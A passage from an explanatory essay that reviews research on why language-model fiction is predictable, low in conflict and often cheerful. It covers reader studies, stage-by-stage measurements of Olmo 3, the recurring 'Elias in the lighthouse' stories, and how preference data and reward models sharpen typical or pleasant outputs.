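However, shared habits can't easily explain everything. People wrote the StoryStar collection, but its whole-story no-rate is close to the models', so human authorship alone doesn't produce a high score. Model authorship doesn't guarantee a low score either, since Sonnet 4.6's late no-rate rose from 0.14 to 0.34 when it planned its stories in detail first. If Qwen had memorised some of the older *New Yorker* stories, their endings would have been easier for it to guess, which would have narrowed the gap.

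One way to test whether an ending can be guessed early is to ask people to guess it, but their guesses can differ a lot from those of a reader who believes whatever the text suggests. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) compared the two on detective stories. On the Sherlock Holmes story "The Man with the Twisted Lip", people did worse than this "gullible reader", probably because people who know detective fiction expect a twist and rule out the obvious suspect.

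Detective stories also show why a high no-rate is not a sign of quality. In a fair mystery, a brilliant reader gradually settles on the culprit well before the detective names him. A bad mystery whose solution comes out of nowhere would get a better score, because even that reader is uncertain until the last page. Sui and colleagues accept this and call unpredictability necessary but not sufficient for tension.

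A good story may not even need a high no-rate. Joy Williams's "The Fellow", one of the *New Yorker* stories, has a no-rate of 0.403, far below the models' average. In it, someone staying at a writers' retreat disappears during a flood, and a dog starts talking. Sui and colleagues attribute the low rate to a minimal plot in which each small revelation makes the ending briefly guessable, until the next one upsets the guess. They also measure such reversals by the share of checks at which the no-rate turns sharply. That share is 0.34 for "The Fellow", compared with an average of 0.20 for the magazine's stories and 0.11 for the models' stories.

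### Six stories and 600 guesses

Sui and colleagues also checked their method against five humanities scholars, who rated six stories from 1 to 5 for how well they held tension. Four of the five gave their highest average ratings to the two stories with high no-rates and their lowest to the two with low no-rates. The overall rank correlation was 0.66, but with only six stories the uncertainty range is −0.50 to 1.00, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

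Individual stories fit the pattern less well than the averages do. The story with the highest no-rate, 0.865, got an average rating of 2.6. The story with the lowest, 0.449, got 2.4, although Qwen guessed its ending correctly about 99% of the time in the last fifth of the story. Models wrote all six stories, so the ratings aren't direct evidence that people find *New Yorker* fiction harder to predict.

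Three of the scholars then checked the model's yes-or-no verdicts on 600 guesses, with two scholars judging each guess. The two agreed 71% of the time, and when they did, the model gave the same answer 68% of the time. In roughly the last third of a story, the scholars agreed with each other more than they did earlier, but the model agreed with them less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement there was 0.50 between the scholars and 0.27 between the model and the scholars. The verdicts are therefore least reliable in the part of the story where the gap between human and model fiction is largest.

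Part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The scholars had to say no unless the specific event in the guess happened. The model could say yes if the guess had similar characters in similar kinds of events, or a matching emotional arc. Under the model's rule, a guess that Marta and Piet make up over dinner would probably count as correct for the ending with the brass key. That rule suits a study of how often stories end in the same mood, but it is looser than what readers usually mean by "predictable".

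### What readers choose

Treating *New Yorker* fiction as the standard assumes a particular kind of reader. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story at the end of a bad day may want to know early that things will turn out all right. Perhaps most people like warm, tidy endings, and model judges reflect popular taste better than literary magazines do.

The best support for this view comes from Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*. They took ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o reduce each to a one-sentence premise, then write a new story from the premise alone. Then 101 people compared the pairs without knowing who had written which story. When asked which story was more enjoyable, they chose the model's 67% of the time.

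One pair of stories is about a father whose drinking and neglect led to the loss of his child. The human-written story ends with him drunk in a children's playground, screaming his daughter's name while other parents hurry their children away. In GPT-4o's story, he sits in the dark with a bottle and a stuffed lion. Near the end he feels "a flicker of resolve" and thinks he might honour his daughter's memory by trying to change.

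The participants also chose one of four definitions of kitsch, then said which story in each pair was kitschier. Among those who defined kitsch as sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing, 85% of votes named the model's story. When these participants called the model's story kitschier, they still had a 64% chance of enjoying it more. The chance was 80% for those who defined kitsch as writing that is easy to take in. Only those who defined it as bad art tended to reject the stories they had called kitschier.

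This is good evidence about GPT-4o's stories as a whole, but the two stories in a pair differ in every sentence, and readers may have preferred the model's clearer prose. To learn which ending readers prefer, researchers would have to give people two otherwise identical versions of the quarrel over the house, one with the brass key and one with the car keys. Neither Klinge and colleagues nor the other reader studies described here did this.

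Trained readers often choose differently from general readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts on writing quality by odds of nearly eight to one. The general readers chose the models' excerpts in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which reanalysed five public datasets, also attributes much of the conflict between earlier studies to differences between readers. Machine-written stories do well when their features match what a group of readers likes, and experts and the general public like different things.

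Professional writers also object to the endings of model-written text. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with authors, lists overly moralistic and predictable endings among writers' complaints, along with clichés and a lack of subtext. These writers were trying to write with a model and presumably wanted something other than its first idea.

The contrast between experts and the public can be exaggerated, though. General readers like plot twists too, or at least don't mind them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, people wrote short stories with or without ideas from an AI system. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more enjoyable and more likely to contain a twist. This suggests that a surprising story can also be enjoyable. It doesn't show that models write surprising endings, because people wrote the stories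 and could take the ideas wherever they wanted.

There is less evidence on newer models. In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a blind quiz that paired passages by famous authors with versions by Claude Opus 4.5. Readers split evenly over a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, according to the blog post *Problems with AI prose*. But as FlowingData (2026) pointed out, the passages were short and isolated, so the writing didn't have to hold together over a longer text. The quiz therefore didn't test whether readers could guess the model's endings early.

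Hiding the authors' names was sensible in all these comparisons. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing* (2026) reports that people enjoy the same text less when they think AI helped to write it. So some public dislike of fiction written by models may have little to do with how it ends.

Readers' tastes also change with their circumstances. Klinge and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that people want familiar, comforting art more when they feel vulnerable and sneer at it when they feel safe. If that is right, the same person might want a comforting story one evening and a less comforting one the next, and a model that always writes the comforting kind would suit them only on the first.

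A vote on a single pair of stories also can't show whether readers would tire of similar ones. Someone who enjoys one story about a small town saved by a festival may be bored by the twentieth. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* makes this criticism of benchmarks, which score each text in isolation and so do not penalise mode collapse. The criticism also applies to reader studies. Klinge and colleagues showed people five pairs at a time, which is probably too few for anyone to tire of reading about a flicker of resolve.

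## One model measured at four stages of training

Comparing a finished chat model with human writers can't show what the model learned from human text and what its developers added afterwards. Tian and colleagues suspected that human feedback was the cause, but they had only the finished GPT-4 to test. Li and colleagues tested Olmo 3 at each stage of its training, so they could see how it changed.

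Li and colleagues compared four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model: the base model, the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation with DPO, and the final model, saved after the reinforcement learning stage, RLVR. The human stories were 3,023 from the *New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, the self-publishing site. They cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had every version of the model write the rest. All four versions share the same architecture and base training, so differences between them mostly come from post-training.

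An emotion classifier then gave each sentence one label, and the researchers grouped the labels into families. The conflict family covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The surprise and curiosity family also includes confusion and realisation. In the quarrel over the house, "You told me in June" would probably count as conflict, "What happened to her piano?" as curiosity, and "They wanted the place furnished" as neutral.

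For the *New Yorker* stories, the shares of sentences were as follows.

| | Human authors | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
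| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the final model wrote less than half as much as they did. Nearly all of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning. Surprise was still above the human level after fine-tuning, but DPO then cut it almost in half. RLVR changed no figure in the table by more than two points.

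Li and colleagues also measured how far each sentence shifts from the subject of the one before. Human authors tend to stay with a subject for a while and then jump. The shifts varied 8% less in size in the base model's continuations than in the human ones, 15% less after fine-tuning, and 22% less after DPO. They became more regular but did not become smaller on average.

In one human story, a snorkeller is floating on gentle waves, wishing the moment would last, when the boat's bell clangs for lunch. In the final model's version, the snorkeller notices a shadow moving along the sand, freezes, and watches it waver and dissolve. The model's version has fewer jumps but is arguably more suspenseful, so a regular rhythm doesn't necessarily mean a lack of tension.

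The model's continuations also grew more alike across different kinds of stories. In the human writing, the combined share of conflict and surprise varied by 17.8 points between the *New Yorker* and the two amateur collections. In the final model's continuations, it varied by 3.3 points.

### Less conflict, but no extra warmth

Warm sentences, which express love, joy, gratitude, caring, admiration or approval, were slightly less common in the final model's writing than in the human authors', while fear and sadness were slightly more common. Post-training raised warmth from the base model's very low 1.5%, but it also raised fear and sadness, and all three changed little after fine-tuning. The final model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories are therefore calmer than the originals but not happier. This flattening probably reduces narrative tension, but it gives little support to the idea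 of a positivity bias.

One of the workshop stories shows the difference. A painter wakes after a strange episode in which a painted room seemed to enter ordinary life. The base model continued with "Something was terribly wrong." The final model wrote that he "sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed". This is mildly pleasant, but the main change is that the threat has gone. (Li and colleagues offer such pairs only as illustrations.)

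These figures are consistent with the tidy endings that Russell and colleagues found, because a reconciliation can consist largely of neutral sentences. A sentence in which Piet takes the brass key from his pocket and lays it in Marta's palm names no emotion. The classifier records only the emotion each sentence expresses, so its results can't show whether the quarrel is over.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote about as much conflict and surprise as the human authors when it continued a *New Yorker* story for the last 60% (42.5% of sentences, against 42.0%), but less when it wrote only the last tenth (29.2%, against 39.5%). After DPO, the share was low wherever the model took over, at 22.6% for the longest continuations and 20.6% for the shortest. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly reduced conflict and surprise in the endings, and that preference optimisation then reduced them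 in the rest of the story.

### Can the base model be trusted as a starting point?

The fall in conflict from 47% to 11% is the most dramatic result in the table, but also the least secure. Li and colleagues suggest that the base model wrote so much conflict because emotionally charged genres are common on the web. But the excess appears only with the *New Yorker* stories. The base model's share of conflict was 12.2% on the workshop stories, compared with 11.2% for the human authors, and 9.7% on StoryStar, compared with 9.9%. If web genres caused the excess, it ought to have appeared in those two sets as well.

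Some of the excess may come from bad text. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged 498 words in only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the human authors. Sentences that long suggest rambling or garbled prose, which base models easily produce at a temperature as high as 1.2. A classifier trained on ordinary literary sentences might well label such prose as confusion or annoyance, which would count towards surprise and conflict.

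The prompts also differed, because the base model received only the story so far, while the other three were instructed to continue it in the same style "to its conclusion", at a given length. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instructions as plain text. The combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79% to 69% for the *New Yorker* stories, still far above the final model's 21%, and hardly changed for the two amateur collections. The wording of the task therefore explains only a small part of the change in emotion.

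Variation in style between the *New Yorker* continuations, by contrast, fell from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 times when the base model got the instructions, and was 0.37 times in the final model. At least for this collection, most of the narrowing in style that seems to come from post-training could therefore come from the prompt, although training clearly narrowed it further.

Two results don't depend on the base model. The first is that surprise halved between fine-tuning and DPO, since both copies had the same instructions and wrote ordinary sentences. The second is the gap between the final model and the human authors. Conflict made up 5.9% of the model's sentences on the workshop stories, against the authors' 11.2%, and 5.2% against 9.9% on StoryStar, so the shortage of conflict holds for amateur fiction too. The shortage of surprise in these stories is slight, at 13.6% against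 15.2% and 12.1% against 13.3%.

If the instruction data in Olmo 3's base training already had a calming effect, the comparison misses it.

### Three other families of models

Li and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, though only with the base model and the finished chat model of each. The next table gives the combined share of conflict and surprise before and after post-training, with the human authors' share in brackets. (The *New Yorker* baselines differ because each family continued a different subset of the stories.)

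| | *New Yorker* | Workshop stories | StoryStar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 39% (41%) | 44% → 29% (25%) | 30% → 29% (23%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% → 35% (37%) | 58% → 56% (25%) | 57% → 56% (23%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% → 33% (33%) | 48% → 28% (25%) | 47% → 25% (23%) |

The share fell in all nine comparisons, so the decline is not unique to Olmo 3. But only Olmo 3 ended far below the human authors. The chat models in these comparisons came within about two points of the human share on the *New Yorker* stories and stayed above it on the amateur stories, where Llama's share was more than twice the human one.

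This weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments. They reject the idea that post-training works like a good editor, who cuts excess emotion and steadies the prose, partly because the final Olmo 3 model ended up much more neutral than published fiction. The other three families seem to fit that idea much better, at least for the *New Yorker* stories. The combined share could hide a shortage of conflict offset by extra surprise, so the comparison doesn't settle whether these models lack conflict in particular.

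These measurements also can't show what in the training caused the change. Li and colleagues list several candidates, including the businesslike prose in fine-tuning data and raters who reward conventional continuations. Researchers would have to retrain the model, changing one factor at a time, to tell which were responsible.

### Did models inherit their optimism from people?

A rival explanation is that the optimism comes from pretraining. If human writing is optimistic, a model that learns to predict it should be optimistic too, even without feedback from raters.

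In 1969, Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* summarises as a universal tendency to use positive words more often and more diversely than negative ones. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues tested it on English in *Positivity of the English Language* (2012). They paid people to rate the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four large collections by how each word made them feel, from 1 (least happy) to 9 (most happy). The share of words scoring above the neutral 5 was 72% for Twitter, 79% for books, 78% for the *New York Times* and 64% for song lyrics.

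The same group then extended the work to 24 collections in ten languages, with about five million ratings. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014) reports that the median word was positive in every collection. Other researchers disputed whether the bias holds equally for common and rare words. *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015) treats that as a side issue that doesn't change the overall bias.

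Most common words are pleasant, but that alone doesn't explain stories in which people make up. The raters saw each word by itself, and pleasant words such as "mother", "home" and "laughed" could all appear in a bitter quarrel about a house. A footnote in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) mentions a reviewer's suggestion that people assume the nicest meaning of a word when they see it out of context. If so, the rating method itself produces some of the bias. Dodds and colleagues also warn that their result does not mean that all texts are positive. When they used their word scores to plot the mood of three long novels, *The Count of Monte Cristo* rose at the end, while *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* both ended low.

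Positivity bias means being more optimistic than human writing, but a model that faithfully copied human writing would only match its optimism. Inheritance could produce a gap only if the training text were much more optimistic than the human text chosen for comparison. This is possible, since the web contains far more than literary fiction.

If so, the base model should already show the gap, but Olmo 3's does not. Its continuations contained less warmth than the *New Yorker* authors' own, and about as much conflict as the human text in the two amateur collections. Even if garbled sentences account for all of the excess conflict on the *New Yorker* stories, there is no sign that the base model avoids conflict. The shortage appears only after supervised fine-tuning. A model learns many kinds of endings in pretraining, including reconciliations and walkouts, and post-training changes how often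 it picks each one.

This test is limited because the base model was continuing stories that people had begun, and a sad opening makes a sad continuation more likely. The base model might be more cheerful if it chose its own subject. Book reviews give a more direct measure of tone, because the models wrote them from little more than a title.

### Book reviews that turned positive

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) collected ten human reviews from Goodreads for each of 742 books and had language models write up to ten more. They used a classifier to mark each review as positive or negative. They then counted the books whose share of positive reviews was above 0.95, which means all ten for a book with ten reviews.

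Human reviews were that unanimous for 2.8% of the books. Reviews from the base version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, were that unanimous for 5.9%. The figure was 44.7% for Vicuna, which another team made from Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning, and 82.1% for Llama 2's official chat version, whose training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 praised every book every time. When the researchers asked for reviews in the voices of particular people, the chat version's figure fell to 58.1%, still about twenty times the human level.

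Post-training clearly made these models more cheerful. They are old models, but the pattern fits an even earlier observation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that, in tests about race and religion, models trained with RLHF wrote much more positively than plain language models did.

Reviews may have become positive while story continuations became neutral partly because a review has to take a side. A model that has learned to avoid harshness can continue a story in a flat, neutral voice, but when it avoids harshness in a review, it ends up writing praise. How much freedom the task gives the model probably matters too. Li and colleagues point out that the human-written opening anchors the tone of a continuation, and they expect larger effects when a model writes a story from scratch. The happy endings ChatGPT gave its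 hundred fantasy stories would fit that expectation.

The small gap between human reviewers and the Llama 2 base model could reflect some inherited optimism, but it is three percentage points out of a total of nearly eighty. Wu and colleagues cite the research on positive words, but as evidence that people prefer positive text, a preference that raters would then pass on to the model through their choices.

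### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

Llama 2's chat version wrote much more positive reviews than Vicuna, and Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces diversity the most. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Vicuna isn't an intermediate stage in the chat version's training. A different team trained it on different data, and either difference could have affected the reviews.

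It is easy to attribute a model's behavior to the wrong stage of training. An older, widely read online post described the strangely narrow answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and connected them with RLHF. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, for example, the model gave 97 disproportionately often. OpenAI then disclosed that it had not used reinforcement learning on that model, only fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

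Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, followed this up in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from around the time of GPT-4's release in 2023. They tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. Over a handful of prompts, they saw no consistent tendency for the tuned models to be narrower than the base model. They also had a theoretical reason to expect this, since RLHF normally penalizes drifting too far from the probabilities of the model it started from, and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't.

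Their measure was *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates it on one. That works for random numbers but badly for stories, as a commenter under the post objected. Suppose Marta is about equally likely to smile, laugh or let out a long breath. The entropy is high, yet all three continuations lead to the brass key. The commenter cited an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model's stories all end in a wedding party, however differently they get there. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems "hopelessly Hallmarkesque" and text-davinci-002's much more varied, which is the opposite of what the entropy figures would lead one to expect.

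Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, instead studied 4,374 whole stories from three OpenAI models, including text-davinci-003. Hamilton prompted the models to write as particular kinds of people, such as an American man. Later models were worse at sounding like different authors. OpenAI changed more than one thing between versions, so this result does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. But it does show that collapse can be obvious in stories when next-token entropy gives little sign of it.

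Olmo 3's stages allow a more careful answer than any of these comparisons. Most of the conflict disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, so a model can lose it without reinforcement learning, which partly supports the Conjecture researchers. The big drop in surprise came with DPO, which learns from preference pairs but is not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning came last and changed little, but its rewards came largely from checking answers to problems. A reward model trained on human taste might have changed the stories much more. People who blame RLHF are usually blaming both the preference data and the algorithm that learns from it, and the Olmo 3 results point considerably more to the preference data.

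### Elias in the lighthouse

Olmo 3's training data is public too, so researchers can search it for the source of a habit. Hamilton and Mimno did this in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026). They asked each of four models for a story 5,000 times, with no further guidance. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. Half had a lighthouse, nearly half a keeper, and more than a quarter a character called Elias. The other words were the names Mara and Elara and six more occupations, including clockmaker, baker and librarian. In a typical opening, Elias has kept the light for forty years and climbs two hundred and twelve steps to it every night. These results are evidence of flattening and of a preference for cosy settings, but they don't show whether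 the stories resolve neatly, because Hamilton and Mimno did not examine the endings.

The name Elias, one of the eleven words, occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 recent novels and 2,428 times per million in the models' stories. It was also rare in Olmo 3's pre-training data. It was more common in the stories used for post-training, at about 53 per million, but still far less common than in the models' output. Of 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 contained any of the eleven words. Copying words in proportion to their frequency in the training data can't produce this result. This counts against simple inheritance in general, because it means a model can tell a story often even if that story isn't common at any stage of its training.

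Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the frequency of these words in pre-training or post-training data cannot explain their dominance, and they leave the cause open. They report that the share of stories with one of the words rises from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But the fine-tuning data contains many more stories, so it has most of the examples, with 2,092 against 548 in the DPO data. They write in the abstract that the words "are found in preference data" that all current models have probably used. Li and colleagues go further and cite the study as having traced the recurring names and settings to preference data, which the body of the paper does not establish.

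Hamilton and Mimno also counted words only in the answer the judge preferred from each pair, whereas DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected stories, the pairs would do little to teach the model to favour them. Counting the words in the rejected stories would be a simple way to check.

Many of the post-training stories come from real conversations with chatbots, and they are full of fan fiction, toilet humour and sex. Hamilton and Mimno guess that the model learns to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, and writes instead about inoffensive subjects such as an old man tending a lighthouse. If they are right, some of the gentleness of model-written fiction could be a by-product of caution, even if no rater ever preferred a gentle story.

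## How preference data and reward models favour pleasant text

When Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, he and his colleagues accidentally trained a GPT model too far on a reward for positive sentiment. Its continuations then always reached a wedding party, whatever the opening. Most of the stories got there sensibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

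This is a second-hand anecdote from an online post, and the reward was unusual because it was another model's score for positive sentiment. In ordinary preference tuning, raters choose the better of two answers to a request, so they would seldom favour an irrelevant wedding party. One plausible explanation for the weddings is that the sentiment model classified them as positive with more confidence than any other happy event, so a wedding earned the highest score however the story began.

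The accident shows what can happen when training rewards pleasantness directly and with too little restraint. It helps explain ordinary chat models only if their preference data also favours pleasantness, though more weakly, and if training can turn that weak preference into a strong tendency.

### How a small lean grows

The second condition is easier to check, because it follows from how the training works. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a number called β (beta) times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. If training reached its ideal result, every possible text would follow a simple rule, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, restate:

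new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 100%. The larger β is, the less the rewards move the model from where it started. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same amount to all of them cancels out in the scaling.

Suppose the starting model gives the quarrel over the house a hopeful ending 60% of the time and an open one 40% of the time. The hopeful ending's reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. Dividing 0.5 by β gives 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the hopeful ending's weight rises from 60 to about 443 while the open ending's stays at 40. Scaled to add up to 100%, those weights become about 92% and 8%. The hopeful share would be 71% with β at 1 and 99.6% with β at 0.1. As β approaches zero, the highest-scoring text's share approaches 100%, which is roughly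 what happened with the weddings.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two rewards into the chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring text. A gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance, which is a mild preference. Yet a model that wrote hopeful endings 60% of the time, trained on raters who chose them 62% of the time, ends up writing them 92% of the time. The raters compared two stories at a time, and nobody asked them what share of all stories should end hopefully. The reward model also scores each story alone, so it rewards a brass key as much in the hundredth story as in the first.

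Training in practice stops short of the ideal result, so the rule gives only the direction and approximate size of the change. The rule also applies to DPO, which has no separate reward model but is designed to reach a result of the same form.

Collecting more preference data would not remove the effect, because it would only measure the 62% more precisely. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers works differently. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four models. With enough data, this ratio came close to 1 for all four. But that result depends on training with a fair sample of what people say, and the example answers developers collect to fine-tune an assistant are not a fair sample of how people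 end stories.

### A taste for the familiar

The example assumed that raters lean towards hopeful endings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a more general lean, towards text that feels familiar. They call it *typicality bias* and connect it with findings in psychology. People tend to like things more after meeting them often, for instance, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. (The paper's title refers to a prompting technique that the researchers propose as a remedy.)

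To measure how familiar a text is, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives it. They then write the reward as a sum of two parts:

reward = quality + α × log(old probability)

The number α (alpha) is the strength of the bias, and at zero there is none. When this reward goes into the earlier rule, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the second part becomes the old probability raised to the power α/β. The rule already contains the old probability once, so the two combine:

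new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the endings that were already most likely. Suppose the quarrel has three equally good endings: Marta and Piet make up (50%), she walks out (30%), or they go on arguing (20%). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the exponent is 3. Cubing the three probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which scale to about 78%, 17% and 5%. Sampling at a low temperature uses the same arithmetic, but here training has built the effect into the model.

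The three endings in this example are equally good, so a slight preference for familiar text determines which one is favoured. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect this bias to matter most in creative writing, where a quarrel, for instance, can end well in many ways. In arithmetic, the reward for the one right answer would outweigh the bias.

Sharpening could also help explain why the name of Elias the lighthouse keeper was far more common in the models' stories than in Olmo 3's training data. It can make an uncommon name dominate if that name starts out even a little more likely than each alternative. If one name has a 2% chance and 98 others have 1% each, an exponent of 10 raises the first to 91%. An exponent of 10 is very large, though, and nobody has shown that Elias started with such a lead.

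Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, both with a margin of 0.07.

That is good evidence that α is above zero, but the estimate can't be used directly in the exponent. Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the rule uses the log-probability of the whole text. If α is 0.57 on the per-token scale and β is 0.25, a story whose tokens are each about 10% more probable than a rival's gets only about a quarter more weight, much less than cubing the odds would give it. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A more probable answer may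 be clearer or better organised, and raters who call it more helpful for that reason aren't showing a bias.

Typical text also isn't necessarily pleasant. If walking out had been the 50% ending, the same sharpening would have produced bitter stories. Typicality bias explains flattening well, but it explains positivity only where the most familiar ending is already happy. It also can't account for the conflict that Olmo 3 lost during supervised fine-tuning, before it was trained on any preference pairs. Skobelev and colleagues cite work showing that model families differ in which training stage reduces variety the most.

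### Do raters prefer positive answers?

Some of the evidence for a bias towards positivity in particular comes from preference data. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* compared the sentiment of preferred and dispreferred answers in PRISM, where people rated chat models' answers, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated them. The preferred answers were more positive on average in both datasets, and the gap was larger in PRISM.

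The paper's text reports that the gaps are statistically significant but not how big they are. The two sets contain almost 650,000 answers in total, enough to make even a trivial gap significant. Preferred answers also outnumber dispreferred ones by more than two to one, so the answers are not matched one to one, and differences between the questions might account for some of the gap. The researchers describe the link from preference data to over-positive models as correlational.

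In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000 tokens. All ten tended to score positive words above negative ones. One small model gave its top score to "LOVE", while another from the same developer gave its top score to "freedom".

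That result is unsurprising given the question. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher. These reward models therefore differ from the one behind the wedding parties, which gave cheerful text a high score whatever the request. A request for a tragedy should change what an ordinary reward model scores highly, which fits ChatGPT's success in writing unhappy endings when the prompt called for them.

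One asymmetry remained for the "greatest" question, where scores rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern, and nine did when the question said "best". Only five showed the reverse pattern for the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues point out that raters normally pick the better answer, which may make reward models better at distinguishing between positive texts than between negative ones. If this carries over from single words to stories, which nobody has tested, a reward model would tell a moving reconciliation from a clumsy one more reliably than a good bleak ending from a bad one.

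The same study found that common words scored higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for sentiment. After that, word frequency still had an effect in only two of the ten models for "best", but in five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This gives some independent support for typicality bias. Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the base models on which developers build reward models.

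### Evidence that sentiment hardly matters

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general taste for cheerfulness. It analyses Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of more than 160,000 pairs of conversations in which raters chose the more helpful or less harmful continuation. The correlation with being chosen was 0.017 for sentiment and −0.007 for markers of politeness, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The chosen texts contained slightly more joy and love, and the rejected ones slightly more anger.

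A correlation of 0.017 means that the more positive text in a pair was chosen roughly 51 times in 100. If hopeful endings had only this advantage, the 60% in the earlier example would rise to about 64% with β at 0.25, and to only 77% with β at 0.05. This advantage alone would not produce a hundred happy endings in a hundred stories.

But the method may have hidden a larger effect. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair usually differ only in the last answer. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of 956 characters for chosen texts and 940 for rejected ones, far longer than the last answers in their examples, which suggests that they scored whole conversations. If so, most of the text in each pair was identical, and the scores would have greatly understated any difference between the last answers. Scoring only the last answers would show how much the shared text reduced that difference.

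An average over all requests can also hide a strong preference in a few of them. Sentiment barely affects the quality of instructions for resetting a router, but it could matter a great deal in a story. None of these analyses reports a separate result for fiction, which one would need to explain how models end stories.

A weak pattern in the data can also become a stronger one in the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found this happening with jargon. In a sample of the data used to train four reward models, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. On new pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time.

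### Cheerfulness or quality?

Even if preferred answers are more positive, raters may be choosing them for other reasons. A helpful answer often sounds more positive than an unhelpful one because it offers a solution, so even a reward model that measured quality perfectly would give positive answers higher scores on average.

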